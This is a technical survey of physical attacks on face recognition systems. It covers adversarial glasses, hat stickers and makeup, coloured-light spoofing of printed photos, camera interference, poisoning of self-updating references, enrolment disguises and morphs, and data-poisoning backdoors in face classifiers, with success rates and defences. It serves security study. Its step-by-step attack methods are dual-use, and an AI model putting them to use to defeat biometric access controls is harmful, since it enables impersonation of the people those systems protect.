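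The weights $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ set how much similarity the attacker gives up for a pattern that prints and photographs well. Komkov and Petiushko (2019) found in *AdvHat* that the printability term made no difference in their experiments and dropped it.

### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues ran the experiment that started research on worn patterns. They printed frames for about 22 cents each, attached them to real glasses and photographed three wearers, the paper's first three authors. In each session they took 30 to 50 photos of one person, who stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly.

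The study used three closed-set networks. The largest recognised 2,622 celebrities, so the researchers could attack it only by editing image files. They trained the other two to recognise 10 and 143 people, including those who wore the frames. The attacker knew the weights of each network. The table shows the share of photos in which the frames worked. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence in the target also exceeded a threshold, as a careful operator would require.

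| Network | Wearer | Obfuscation | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Second | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Third (larger frames) | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Obfuscation worked for everyone, but the third wearer needed frames that covered 10% of the image to fool the smaller network. None of his photos with the ordinary frames fooled it. He was the only person in that network's training data who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

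The success of impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. The first wearer, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photos, while two other pairs succeeded about one time in six. Sharif and colleagues point out that one in six may be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts. But with the threshold in place, those two pairs never succeeded, so more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped.

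The experiment showed that an attack using a worn object can work through a real camera. It is weaker evidence about current systems, which compare embeddings instead of choosing among 10 or 143 known people. The test included no antispoofer. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, and succeeded in all four impersonations they attempted, with an average of 25 to 134 queries each. For those attacks they drew the glasses onto image files instead of wearing them.

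The group's later paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), reports frames that are more robust and less conspicuous.

### Hats and makeup

AdvHat applied the attack to an extractor trained with the margin-based ArcFace loss. Komkov and Petiushko printed a rectangular sticker, put it on a hat just above the eyes and tried to lower the wearer's similarity to their own reference. Their simulation of the sticker bent it around the hat, tilted it and slightly varied the alignment.

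They tested ten people aged 5 to 36 under fixed conditions, with a separate sticker for each. Similarity fell by more than 0.5 for all but two, both children under ten whose similarity was already low before the attack. Only one person's similarity stayed above 0.2. Thresholds for this extractor ranged from about 0.33 to 0.82, depending on how many false acceptances the operator tolerated, so the stickers would have defeated nearly all one-to-one checks.

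Komkov and Petiushko also photographed four of the ten people in eight head positions and under three kinds of lighting, and describe the attack as working across shooting conditions. However, the attacker knew the extractor's weights, and the stickers were designed only for obfuscation.

Makeup looks more natural than a sticker, but it is harder to reproduce. In one early attack that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers calculated which parts of a face mattered most to a substitute model, designed the makeup in a virtual makeup program and had a makeup artist apply it. Later projects used generative networks to design realistic eye makeup. One of them, AdvEye, switched to tattoo-like eyeshadow patches because makeup applied by hand varied too much between applications.

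### Photos, replays and masks

Bob can also hold up a photo of Alice, play a video of her on a tablet or wear a mask of her face. Biometrics researchers call these presentation attacks. They require no optimisation and no knowledge of the model. The feature extractor works correctly, because the picture does show Alice's face. Only the antispoofer, or a person watching, can stop the attack.

When someone wears adversarial glasses, the antispoofer correctly classifies them as a live person, but the extractor gets their identity wrong. An antispoofer that looks for paper and screens may therefore be of little help, although a printed pattern on the face could still trigger it.

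The usual term "presentation attack" can cover both showing the camera a printed photo and wearing an adversarial pattern on a live face. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, list adversarial glasses alongside masks as tools for presentation attacks. A test result for "presentation attacks" can therefore refer to either kind, and a system that blocks printed photos may still be vulnerable to patterns on a live face.

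### A printed photo under coloured light

AdvColor, an attack from *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, combines the two approaches. The attacker presents a printed photo of the victim and shines coloured light on it so that the antispoofer classifies the print as a live face. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of attacks on smartphones, puts attacks that exploit capture conditions in their own category.

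The search is simple because a colour consists of only three numbers. AdvColor tries a group of colours, checks which of the resulting images the antispoofer classifies as live, and moves the group towards the colours that worked. It needs only the antispoofer's yes-or-no decision. To account for real conditions, it averages over changes in brightness, angle, blur and glare, and favours images that would pass a face quality check.

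In simulation, this preparation took AdvColor an average of about 24,000 queries with the random changes, compared with 76 without them. Four established query attacks, adapted for comparison, failed completely once the random changes were included.

For the physical test, the researchers lit printed photos with a coloured lamp, photographed them with an iPhone on a tripod and ran the pictures through the antispoofer and matcher on a computer. Under ordinary light, 7% of the prints fooled the antispoofer. In the most effective set-up, coloured light raised this to 96%, and the attack succeeded against the whole pipeline 88% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about what the 88% measures. According to one sentence, it is a share of only the photos that had already passed the antispoofer and the quality check, which would make the share of all attempts lower.

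Some colours worked on many photos, so an attacker could reuse them without a new search. With the best of these colours and the camera facing the print directly, the attack fooled the antispoofer 95% of the time and the whole pipeline 87% of the time. With the camera at 30 degrees and the lamp straight on, the rates fell to 60% and 42%.

The researchers tried 500 of their coloured photos on two commercial antispoofers, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. They had picked the colours and angles at random because the products limited access, so an attack tuned to either product might do better. But the products also had protections that the laboratory pipeline lacked. Both required the area around the face to be visible, which exposed the edges of the paper, and one often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before they reached the antispoofer.

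The researchers trained an antispoofer on coloured images to resist AdvColor. It misclassified 19% of images in randomly chosen colours, compared with 40% or more for eight existing defences. But when they ran AdvColor again to find colours that worked on the new model, the attack fooled the antispoofer 85% of the time in simulation and the whole pipeline 77% of the time.

The paper also reports a survey of 40 people in industry about which attacks worry them. The researchers recruited them anonymously through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them examples of each kind of attack and its reported performance. 78% considered attacks with visible changes more harmful than attacks with tiny pixel changes, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. All 40 agreed that cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening, and half said that some customers had already reported problems with visible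 attacks.

The survey is a useful corrective to research that mostly tries to make changes invisible, since there may be nobody at the door to notice them. But it is weak evidence about actual risk, because the sample was small, the survey measured opinions, and the researchers' own attack was one of the options.

### Interfering with the camera

An attacker can also leave the face alone and interfere with the camera. Early attempts used infrared light, which people can't see but some sensors detect. Wang and colleagues note that filters in modern cameras have made this less practical. Other attacks use lights that flicker too quickly for people to notice but leave stripes in the image, because many sensors read out a picture row by row.

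Fitzsimmons and Czajka used electromagnetic interference to add moving vertical lines to the picture from a phone's front camera. They held a transmitting coil within about three centimetres of the phone, an unmodified Samsung. Instead of using live faces, they displayed photos of 50 people on a laptop screen and recorded each with the phone for eight seconds. They ran seven face matchers on the recordings but didn't try to unlock the phone.

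The table shows false rejection rates with each matcher set to accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

| Matcher | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l (ArcFace loss) | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 (ArcFace loss) | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

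The paper's headline result, a rise in false rejections to 100%, occurred only with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model not designed for faces. The result for VeriLook matters more because VeriLook is a commercial face matcher. It failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people. The two large ArcFace models were unaffected, and the other three changed by two or three percentage points.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka count the attack as successful against five of the seven matchers. By their definition, the attack succeeds against a person if the false rejection rate rises at all.

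The comparison itself also has problems. According to the paper, the error rates come from matching frames of the same eight-second clip with one another, so both images in a pair contain the interference. A deployed system would compare a disturbed probe with a clean reference from enrolment. The threshold is also uncertain, because the researchers set it using only 1,225 pairs of different people, and one in 1,000 of those is about one pair.

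The interference is better suited to blocking recognition than to impersonation. At the strict threshold in the table, VGG-Face matched 14% of disturbed identities to someone else and VeriLook matched 2%, while the other matchers matched none. At a threshold that wrongly accepts 5% of pairs, three matchers matched 88% to 96% of disturbed identities to someone else, but most of those false matches probably had little to do with the interference. At that threshold, an undisturbed face compared with 49 other people would match at least one of them about 92% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

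### From the laboratory to deployed systems

Most physical attacks have not been tested on a complete system in ordinary use. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes 30 papers whose attacks used something worn, stuck on or painted. It cites 26 as laboratory evaluations, in which researchers control the lighting and camera position and pass the photos to a model or an online service. It cites only four as tests of complete systems in uncontrolled conditions, such as attempts to unlock a phone or use a commercial app.

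The samples are also small and the conditions narrow. The three wearers in the eyeglass study posed in one kind of room, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that street surveillance would be harder to evade because the attacker controls neither the light nor the distance. They do not report whether a pair of frames still worked on a later day, which would be easy to check and matters to anyone who wants to reuse them.

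One of the larger recent tests is *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), in which Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for simple painted patterns that would hide anyone's identity. They took 1,120 photos of 20 people with three patterns, having first simulated the paint on photos from LFW. With colours limited to a fixed palette, one pattern reduced the accuracy of FaceNet, the model it was designed on, to 4%, but IResNet50, a newer extractor, still reached 83%.

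The simulation overstated the effect on real faces, though it mostly ranked the patterns and the models in the right order. Simulated success rates are therefore useful for choosing between patterns, but they are poor estimates of success at a real camera. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found the patterns highly effective against convolutional networks, the older design, and less consistent against transformers, a newer type of network.

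*Ghost Attack* (2026) tests an attack based on an optical illusion and warns that it threatens indoor security systems and biometric kiosks. Like the interference study, it used faces that a camera had recaptured from a laptop screen instead of live subjects. It argues that live subjects would not have changed its conclusions, because the matchers still recognised the recaptured faces and the antispoofers rejected fewer than 6.67% of them when no attack was under way.

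The second part of that argument supports the opposite conclusion. A face on a laptop screen is a replay attack, which an antispoofer is meant to reject. If the antispoofers accepted more than 93% of such pictures as live, fooling them is weak evidence that an attack would succeed at a kiosk whose antispoofer works.

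## Poisoning the enrolled faces

Adversarial glasses get Bob past the camera only while he is wearing them. If he can change Alice's stored reference instead, he can come back with nothing on his face and the system will still match him to her. He can do this when the system enrols someone or updates a reference, without touching the feature extractor. (If an operator fills a gallery with photos scraped from the web, decoy photos that people post on purpose can end up in it too.)

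### References that update themselves

A reference becomes less accurate as its owner ages, grows a beard or starts wearing glasses, so some systems keep updating it. In the simplest method, self-update, the system assumes that any probe that matches closely enough is genuine and blends it into the stored reference. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, gives Apple's Face ID as an example. According to the 2017 documentation it cites, Face ID could add a new sample after a successful unlock, or after a failed one if the user promptly entered the correct passcode. Microsoft's Windows Hello asked for a PIN or password before updating.

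Suppose that after each match, our toy system replaces Alice's reference with the direction halfway between the old reference and the accepted sample. Her reference starts at 0 degrees, and Bob's bare face, at 90, is outside the 60-degree limit. Bob puts on a disguise that moves his face to 50 degrees. The system accepts him as Alice and moves her reference to 25. A second disguise moves his face to 80 degrees, which is 55 from the new reference, so the system accepts him again and moves the reference to 52.5. Bob's bare face is now 37.5 degrees away, so it matches. Alice, at 0, is 52.5 degrees away, so she still matches and has no reason to suspect anything.

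Both disguises had to pass as Alice, so this kind of poisoning requires a working evasion attack. Poisoning still helps Bob because he needs the disguises only twice.

Bob could still lose his access, though. If Alice logs in next with her face at 0, the reference moves back to 26.25, almost 64 degrees from Bob's face. If Bob logs in first, the reference moves to 71.25 and the system rejects Alice at 0. She may then enrol again, which would undo his changes to the reference.

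Bob would do better against a system that keeps every accepted sample and uses the best score. His first sample, at 50 degrees, would stay in the gallery beside Alice's original reference, and his bare face is only 40 degrees from that sample. That one sample would be enough for the system to accept his bare face, and Alice's logins wouldn't remove it.

### How many samples an attacker needs

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, introduced this attack. They studied a system that averages $n$ enrolment photos into one reference $r$ and updates it with each sufficiently similar sample $x$:

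$$r' = r + \frac{x - r}{n}$$

If $n$ stays fixed, every new sample has the same weight. The bisector rule is roughly the case $n = 2$. If $n$ instead grows by one with each update, later samples move the reference less and less.

The fastest attack places each sample on the line from the victim's reference to the attacker's own face, as far along as the system will accept. Let $D$ be the length of that line, and let $d$ be the greatest distance from the current reference at which the system still makes an update. With $n$ fixed, each sample moves the reference by $d/n$. With $n$ growing, the steps shrink to $d/(n+1)$, $d/(n+2)$ and so on, and their sum grows only logarithmically. The number of samples needed to replace the reference completely is therefore at least

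$$n\,\frac{D}{d} \ \text{ with } n \text{ fixed}, \qquad n\left(e^{D/d}-1\right) \ \text{ with } n \text{ growing}$$

With ten enrolment photos and $D$ twice as large as $d$, this is 20 samples for the fixed rule and 64 for the growing one. If $D$ is three times $d$, it is 30 and 191. An attacker can also quickly shift a system that adapts quickly to changes in its user's appearance.

Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack on 40 people, using every possible pair of attacker and victim. The system used principal component analysis, a much older technique than deep networks. An attacker would print each fake face on paper and hold it up to the camera. With $n$ fixed at ten, most attacks replaced the reference after 10 to 20 fake faces, but the attacker could often get in sooner. After five, the system accepted the attacker's own face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1% before the attack,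 and victims could still log in about as often as usual. After ten, it accepted the attacker close to half the time for most victims, but it also rejected the victims much more often.

The system already required a closer match to update a person's reference than to accept a login. The attack still worked, even though this threshold was so strict that most people's references never updated in normal use. But the simulation assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the system, and it left out the victim's own logins, which would have moved the reference back toward the victim's face.

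The group's follow-up, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), extended the attack to several stored references per person, other matching methods and attackers who know less. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes an attacker who doesn't know the stored reference and starts from a similar photo of the victim, perhaps from a social network. In the paper's example, this attacker needed more fake faces but still succeeded.

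### Poisoning with a live face

Lovisotto and colleagues point out that an attacker in these scenarios would have no reason to poison anything, because anyone who can fool the system with a printed face could hold up a photo of the victim whenever they liked. In their version, the attacker appears in person and wears coloured glasses like those of Sharif and colleagues, with a new pair for each sample.

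This attacker has the extractor's weights and knows the matching rule and the update threshold. They have one photo of the victim but don't know the stored reference, so they can't be sure which glasses the system will accept. They practice on photos of other people to learn how much disguise is usually needed. With this method, the system accepted the chosen sample about four times in five. Failed attempts matter because a phone may require a PIN after a few.

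The researchers tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three extractors. Each victim enrolled with ten photos, and the system added every accepted sample without discarding old ones. An attack succeeded if the system accepted at least half of the photos of the attacker without glasses. The ranges span the results for the three extractors.

| Matching rule | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
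|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average of the stored embeddings | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM), a small classifier fitted to the stored embeddings | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Distance to the closest stored embedding | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

Matching to the closest embedding was the least secure method, for the same reason as on the circle. Averaging was safer, but when the average gave more weight to recent samples, the attack's success rate after three attempts rose to between 55% and 86%. The attack barely changed how often the system rejected victims or accepted strangers, so these error rates would do little to reveal it.

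Attackers who had to use a substitute extractor succeeded only about 15% of the time after ten attempts. Most failed at the evasion step because they never produced glasses that the system accepted. Even these attackers had rehearsed on the target system, which a real outsider might not be able to do.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers drew the glasses onto photos, and nobody wore them in front of a camera. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning needs finer control over the embedding than ordinary impersonation does. Printing and lighting would make that control harder, so success rates with real glasses would probably be lower.

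In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) had earlier attacked a system that made its decisions with an SVM trained on FaceNet embeddings. They left FaceNet unchanged and added a single crafted image to the SVM's training data. The most successful attacks raised the authentication error above 50%, which makes the system unreliable but does not necessarily let a chosen attacker in. Lovisotto and colleagues note that the attack also assumed a more powerful attacker than theirs, with powers including knowledge of the victim's stored data and control over the training data.

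### Enrolling in disguise

An attacker with an accomplice inside the organisation doesn't need updates. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), in which an insider enrols while wearing a printed pattern. Anyone who later wears the same pattern can pass as the insider.

Let $x^{(p)}$ be a photo $x$ with the pattern $p$ added, $x_v$ a photo of the insider, and $x_i$ photos of other people. The attacker looks for the pattern that solves

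$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\cos\big(F(x_i^{(p)}),\, F(x_v^{(p)})\big)\Big]$$

In an ordinary impersonation attack, the pattern has to move Bob's face to wherever Alice's reference is. Here the pattern appears in both the enrolment photo and the test photo, so it only has to move everyone to the same place. Suppose a pattern moves every wearer to about 200 degrees on the circle. It would be useless against a gallery with nobody enrolled near there, but once Carol enrols while wearing it, anyone else wearing it can match her reference. An All-to-One backdoor also uses an enrolled insider, but it also requires poisoning the extractor's training data.

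Chen and colleagues designed patterns on one extractor and tested them on five others, using celebrity photos. The patterns worked on 98% to nearly 100% of photos, compared with 24% to 69% for patterns designed to match the insider's uncovered face. Without a pattern, fewer than 1% of photos matched.

In the physical test, five volunteers acted as insiders and five others wore the insiders' patterns, making 25 pairs. When a camera captured both the enrolment and the later attempt, the attack succeeded for 96% of pairs on two commercial services and for 56%, 32% and 8% on three others. The researchers also tested three commercial face recognition devices that check whether a face is live, and let each wearer adjust the pattern up to three times. For the first device, the paper reports success for 13 of the 25 pairs and prints this as 42%, but it is 52%.

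| Device | Pattern alone | Pattern and face mask |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Second | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Third | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The face mask hid most of the features that still distinguished the wearers. In an earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues found that covering a few key facial features made an extractor's outputs for different people more similar. Some of FIBA's success may therefore come from covering the face rather than from the optimised pattern.

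*Light Can Hack Your Face!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack that needs no accomplice. The attacker installs modified LED lights where the victim enrols, which add coloured stripes to the enrolment photo. The attacker later uses similar lighting to reproduce the stripes on their own face.

### One reference for several people

Face morphing blends photos of two or more people into one image, which an attacker then enrols. A morph of Alice and Bob might be at 45 degrees on the circle, where both of them match it without wearing anything special. This has much the same effect as Bob's gradual poisoning, but it takes one step and works even if the system never updates its references.

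Geometry limits how many people can share a reference. If the embeddings of $k$ people are all perpendicular, the best shared reference has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ to each of them, which is 0.71 for two people, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. Two strangers can therefore share a reference at the toy threshold of 0.5, but ten cannot.

*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a physical version of morphing. An insider enrols wearing a patch that moves their embedding towards those of one or more accomplices, who later show their bare faces. The researchers selected accomplices whose faces were easy to combine with the insider's, and counted an attack as successful only if all of them matched. When the attacker knew the extractor, simulated attacks succeeded 99% of the time with one accomplice, 87% with two, 69% with three and 11% with ten. In tests with printed patches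 and 20 volunteers, the success rates on two commercial systems were 86% and 87% with one accomplice, 47% and 41% with two, and 2% or less with three or more.

The extractors in the simulation used thresholds as low as 0.24, at which the formula would allow 17 faces with perpendicular embeddings to share a reference. Far fewer can share one in practice, probably because of limits on how precisely a patch can place the embedding. FIBA has no such limit on the number of people, because everyone wears the pattern again at the camera.

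An attacker may not need to hack a face recognition system to enroll a digital morph. In a survey of 52 users by Wu and colleagues, about half had enrolled by uploading a photo at least some of the time, and an upload page could accept a morph as easily as a photo of someone wearing a patch. Wu and colleagues nevertheless dismiss digital morphs as a physical threat, on the grounds that an attacker would have to hack the system to inject the image.

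### Supervising enrolment

In the same survey, 85% of users said that nobody had supervised their enrolment. The sample is small, but it suggests that supervision would be an inexpensive improvement. If a staff member takes the photo and makes sure nothing covers the face, an insider can't enrol with a patch or submit a morph. This is practical at an office but much harder for a service that enrols customers online. Staff also need to know what to look for, since Wu and colleagues warn that a guard may not recognise a patch as an attack.

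Automated checks are weaker substitutes. Chen and colleagues recommend testing for a live face and looking for patches at enrolment. But FIBA and UniID both use live people, and the devices in the FIBA test already had liveness checks. When Wu and colleagues tried patch defences designed for general image classification against UniID, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time with one accomplice.

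Changing the extractor or the threshold also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues trained an extractor to separate faces that shared an artificial disturbance. Similarity between people wearing the pattern fell at first, but with further training the extractor lost accuracy on ordinary faces and the defence stopped working. Wu and colleagues found that raising the threshold weakened UniID, but at the strictest settings they tested, the system would reject nearly 40% of genuine users.

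### Limiting updates

Requiring a PIN before each update stops Bob unless he knows the PIN, but it makes updating less convenient. A stricter similarity threshold for updates only slows him down. Suppose the toy system updates only when a sample is within 30 degrees of the current reference. Bob can submit samples at 25, 37.5 and 50 degrees, each 25 degrees from the current reference, which move the reference to 12.5, 25 and 37.5 degrees. His bare face is then 52.5 degrees from the reference, so he matches after three samples instead of two.

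A limit measured from the original enrolment is more effective. If the reference can never move more than 25 degrees from where it started, Bob will always be at least 65 degrees away. In *Adversarial biometric recognition* (2015), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues proposed a related defence that discards a run of updates if they quickly move the reference outside a set region. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a new beard or a few years of ageing can also move someone's embedding consistently in one direction. A system could handle those cases by asking for a PIN when a reference reaches the limit.

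### Checking stored embeddings

Lovisotto and colleagues instead look at the direction of the updates. Poisoning samples all pull the reference towards the attacker, while genuine ones tend to scatter. If $c$ is the centre of the user's embeddings and $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ are consecutive updates, the detector calculates

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(c-x_i)\cdot(c-x_{i+1})}{\|c-x_i\|\,\|c-x_{i+1}\|}$$

and flags the pair if the result is too high. Across more than a million genuine updates, the equal error rate was between 5% and 8%, depending on the extractor. It was 11% to 15% for updates in which the user wore glasses, since glasses also shift a face in a consistent direction. These error rates are more tolerable here than at login, because a false alarm only costs the user some recent updates. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second sample, when the system still accepted the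 attacker less than 6% of the time.

Those detection results are for a system that averages its stored embeddings. If a system instead matches to the closest embedding, 38% to 61% of attacks succeed after the first attempt, before the detector has two poisoning samples to compare. The test sequences also contained only poisoning samples. An attacker who let the victim log in between samples might avoid detection, because the detector would then compare each poisoning sample with a genuine one.

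Enrolment attacks need a different check, because they involve no sequence of updates. An operator could ask each new user to return with an uncovered face and see whether it matches the reference. This might catch FIBA, since its pattern replaces much of what identifies the insider. It probably wouldn't catch UniID, because the insider could still log in normally. In a preliminary test by Wu and colleagues, its patch lowered the insider's similarity to their own reference by only about 0.1.

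## Backdoors in models that classify a fixed set of people

An attacker who can add photos to the training data can give a network a backdoor, so that it recognises anyone wearing a certain object as a person the attacker has chosen. Poisoning a gallery, by contrast, changes individual references but not the networks. The first experiments with faces used closed-set models, which have one output for each person in the training data. This makes the attack easier, because the person the attacker wants to impersonate is one of the labels, and the attacker can put that label on the added photos.

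### How training links a trigger to a label

Suppose a company trains a closed-set model on photos of its staff, and an attacker wants to pass as Alice. In a poison-label attack, they add photos of other people wearing the same pair of glasses and label every one "Alice". The company then trains the model as usual. With $n$ clean photos $x_i$ and $m$ poisoned photos $x'_j$, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w;\,x_i,\,y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(w;\,x'_j,\,t)$$

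where $w$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $t$ for the target label, here Alice. The poison rate is $m/(n+m)$. The training software treats both sums in the same way.

The last layer shows why this creates a backdoor. The model scores person $j$ by multiplying the photo's embedding $e$ by that person's column of weights, $W_j \cdot e$, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gives a poisoned photo a probability $p_t$ of being Alice, training changes her column by

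$$\Delta W_t = \eta\,(1-p_t)\,e$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Part of $e$ comes from the wearer's face and part from the glasses. The faces differ from one poisoned photo to the next, and clean photos of the same people push Alice's column away from them. But few clean photos contain the glasses, so almost nothing cancels their part, and it builds up.

Suppose a clean photo of Bob scores 12 for Bob and 4 for Alice. Putting on the glasses adds 0.3 to a component of his embedding that is otherwise zero. If poisoning has given Alice's column a weight of 40 on that component, the glasses add 12 to her score. Her score is then 16 to Bob's 12, and the model assigns her a probability of 98%. Without the glasses, the model still classifies him as Bob.

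Researchers report two measures for a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test photos that the model identifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of photos containing the trigger that it identifies as the target. If clean accuracy stays high, ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor.

### About 50 poisoned photos among 600,000

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested how few photos this takes. (This is a different team from the one that designed FIBA.) Their data-only attacker might be an insider on the team that collects photos, and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. To add a trigger $k$ to a photo $x$, they blended the two:

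$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no trigger) to 1 (only the trigger). At 0.2, a pixel with value 200 in the photo and 50 in the trigger becomes 170. For an accessory such as glasses, the formula applies only to the pixels that the accessory covers.

The attacker can use a faint trigger in training, where a person might inspect the photos, and a stronger one at test time. With 115 training photos that contained a noise pattern at a ratio of 0.2, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the test photos used the same ratio and 97% of the time when they used a ratio of 0.5.

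In the main experiments, the researchers trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people from YouTube. They counted an identification only if the model's confidence exceeded 85%. With an image of sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned photos (0.0095% of the training set) gave a success rate of around 90%. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.8% for an unpoisoned model.

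That tiny share is somewhat misleading, because how often the trigger appears under the target's name during training matters more. The average person in the data had about 470 photos, so 57 poisoned ones would make up roughly a ninth of the photos labelled as the target. To balance the data, Chen and colleagues drew 90 photos of each person in each of the 450 rounds of training, so about ten of the target's 90 would contain the trigger every round.

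The number of poisoned photos needed also depends on the trigger. With a large version of thin black-framed glasses blended faintly into the training photos, 57 poisoned photos gave a success rate of only 7%. The attack needed about ten times as many poisoned photos with these glasses as with the sunglasses, probably because the thin frames cover less of the face.

An even smaller attack used five near-copies of a single photo, all with the wrong label. It succeeded every time, but it was tested only on that same photo with a little random noise added. The model had learned to misidentify one picture, which is much less useful to an attacker at a door than a backdoor that works on new pictures.

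### Real glasses in front of a camera

*Trembling triggers*, a study of backdoors in face recognition, points out that researchers had tested attacks with identical triggers in training and at test time. A real object used as a trigger never looks exactly the same twice, so the danger in practice depends on how a model responds to an approximate trigger.

Chen and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They photographed five friends from five angles, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. For each test, they trained the model on photos of four of the friends in the glasses, together with up to 180 digitally edited photos. They then tried the backdoor with the fifth friend as the attacker, whose face was not in the training data.

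With the sunglasses, two of the five people succeeded in every test photo after 40 poisoned photos. The other three never did, even after 200. The reading glasses were less reliable, although after 80 poisoned photos everyone succeeded in at least one of their five test photos (20%). The test shows that a backdoor can survive a change of face and camera angle, but it is too small to estimate how often this happens.

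In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study with ten volunteers and seven everyday objects. They took 3,205 photos indoors and outdoors, 535 of them without any of the objects. They adapted three pre-trained networks to recognise the volunteers and made each volunteer the target in turn.

The table shows attack success at a poison rate of 25%, with clean accuracy in brackets.

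| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Coloured dots | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

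Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible. This is true for the sunglasses, but several other objects lowered it from 99% or 100% to around 90%, which a developer would probably notice. The success rates also slightly overstate the backdoor's effect, since an unpoisoned model scored 10%, presumably because one in ten test photos showed the target.

The attacks needed poison rates of 15% to 25%, compared with 0.0095% in the earlier study, mostly because the training set was much smaller. Wenger and colleagues trained on about 430 clean photos, so a poison rate of 25% means roughly 140 poisoned photos, similar to the numbers in the earlier study. However, the target had only about 43 clean photos, so more than three quarters of the photos under the target's name would be poisoned, and anyone who looked through them would see the wrong people.

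A second experiment was closer to what a dishonest contributor could do. The researchers added their ten volunteers to a set of 65 public figures and poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' photos, using a public figure as the target. The sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time. The success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

### Why earrings failed

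The tattoos were similar in size to the earrings and worked well, so small size does not seem to explain why the earrings failed. Wenger and colleagues therefore used heat maps to see which parts of the image the network relied on. It relied mostly on the middle of the face, even after training with the earrings as the trigger.

They then edited the photos to move the objects. The earrings succeeded 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. Moving the bandana off the face lowered its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. So position mattered more than the choice of object. This fits the account of training above, because the last layer can learn little from a trigger that barely changes the embedding.

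This limits the attacker's choice of objects only slightly, since many ordinary objects cover part of the face. It also suggests that a tight crop around the face would help the defender a little by removing objects at the edges.

### Poisoned photos with correct labels

In a poison-label attack, anyone who knows Alice or Bob can see that a photo of Bob labelled "Alice" is wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this weakness by using photos of Alice labelled with her own name.

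Simply putting the trigger on Alice usually fails. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) tried this with sunglasses on five pairs of attacker and target, and it never worked for four of them. This is probably because the model already recognises Alice from her face, so $p_t$ is close to 1 and, by the formula for $\Delta W_t$, the model learns almost nothing from the sunglasses.

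The attacks that worked left the sunglasses out of the training photos altogether. They made small changes to photos of Alice so that training on them would have nearly the same effect as training on photos of Bob in sunglasses with her name. The most effective method, gradient matching, looks for changes $r$ that solve

$$\min_{|r_i|\le\varepsilon}\ 1-\cos\big(\nabla_w L_{\text{poison}}(r),\ \nabla_w L_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

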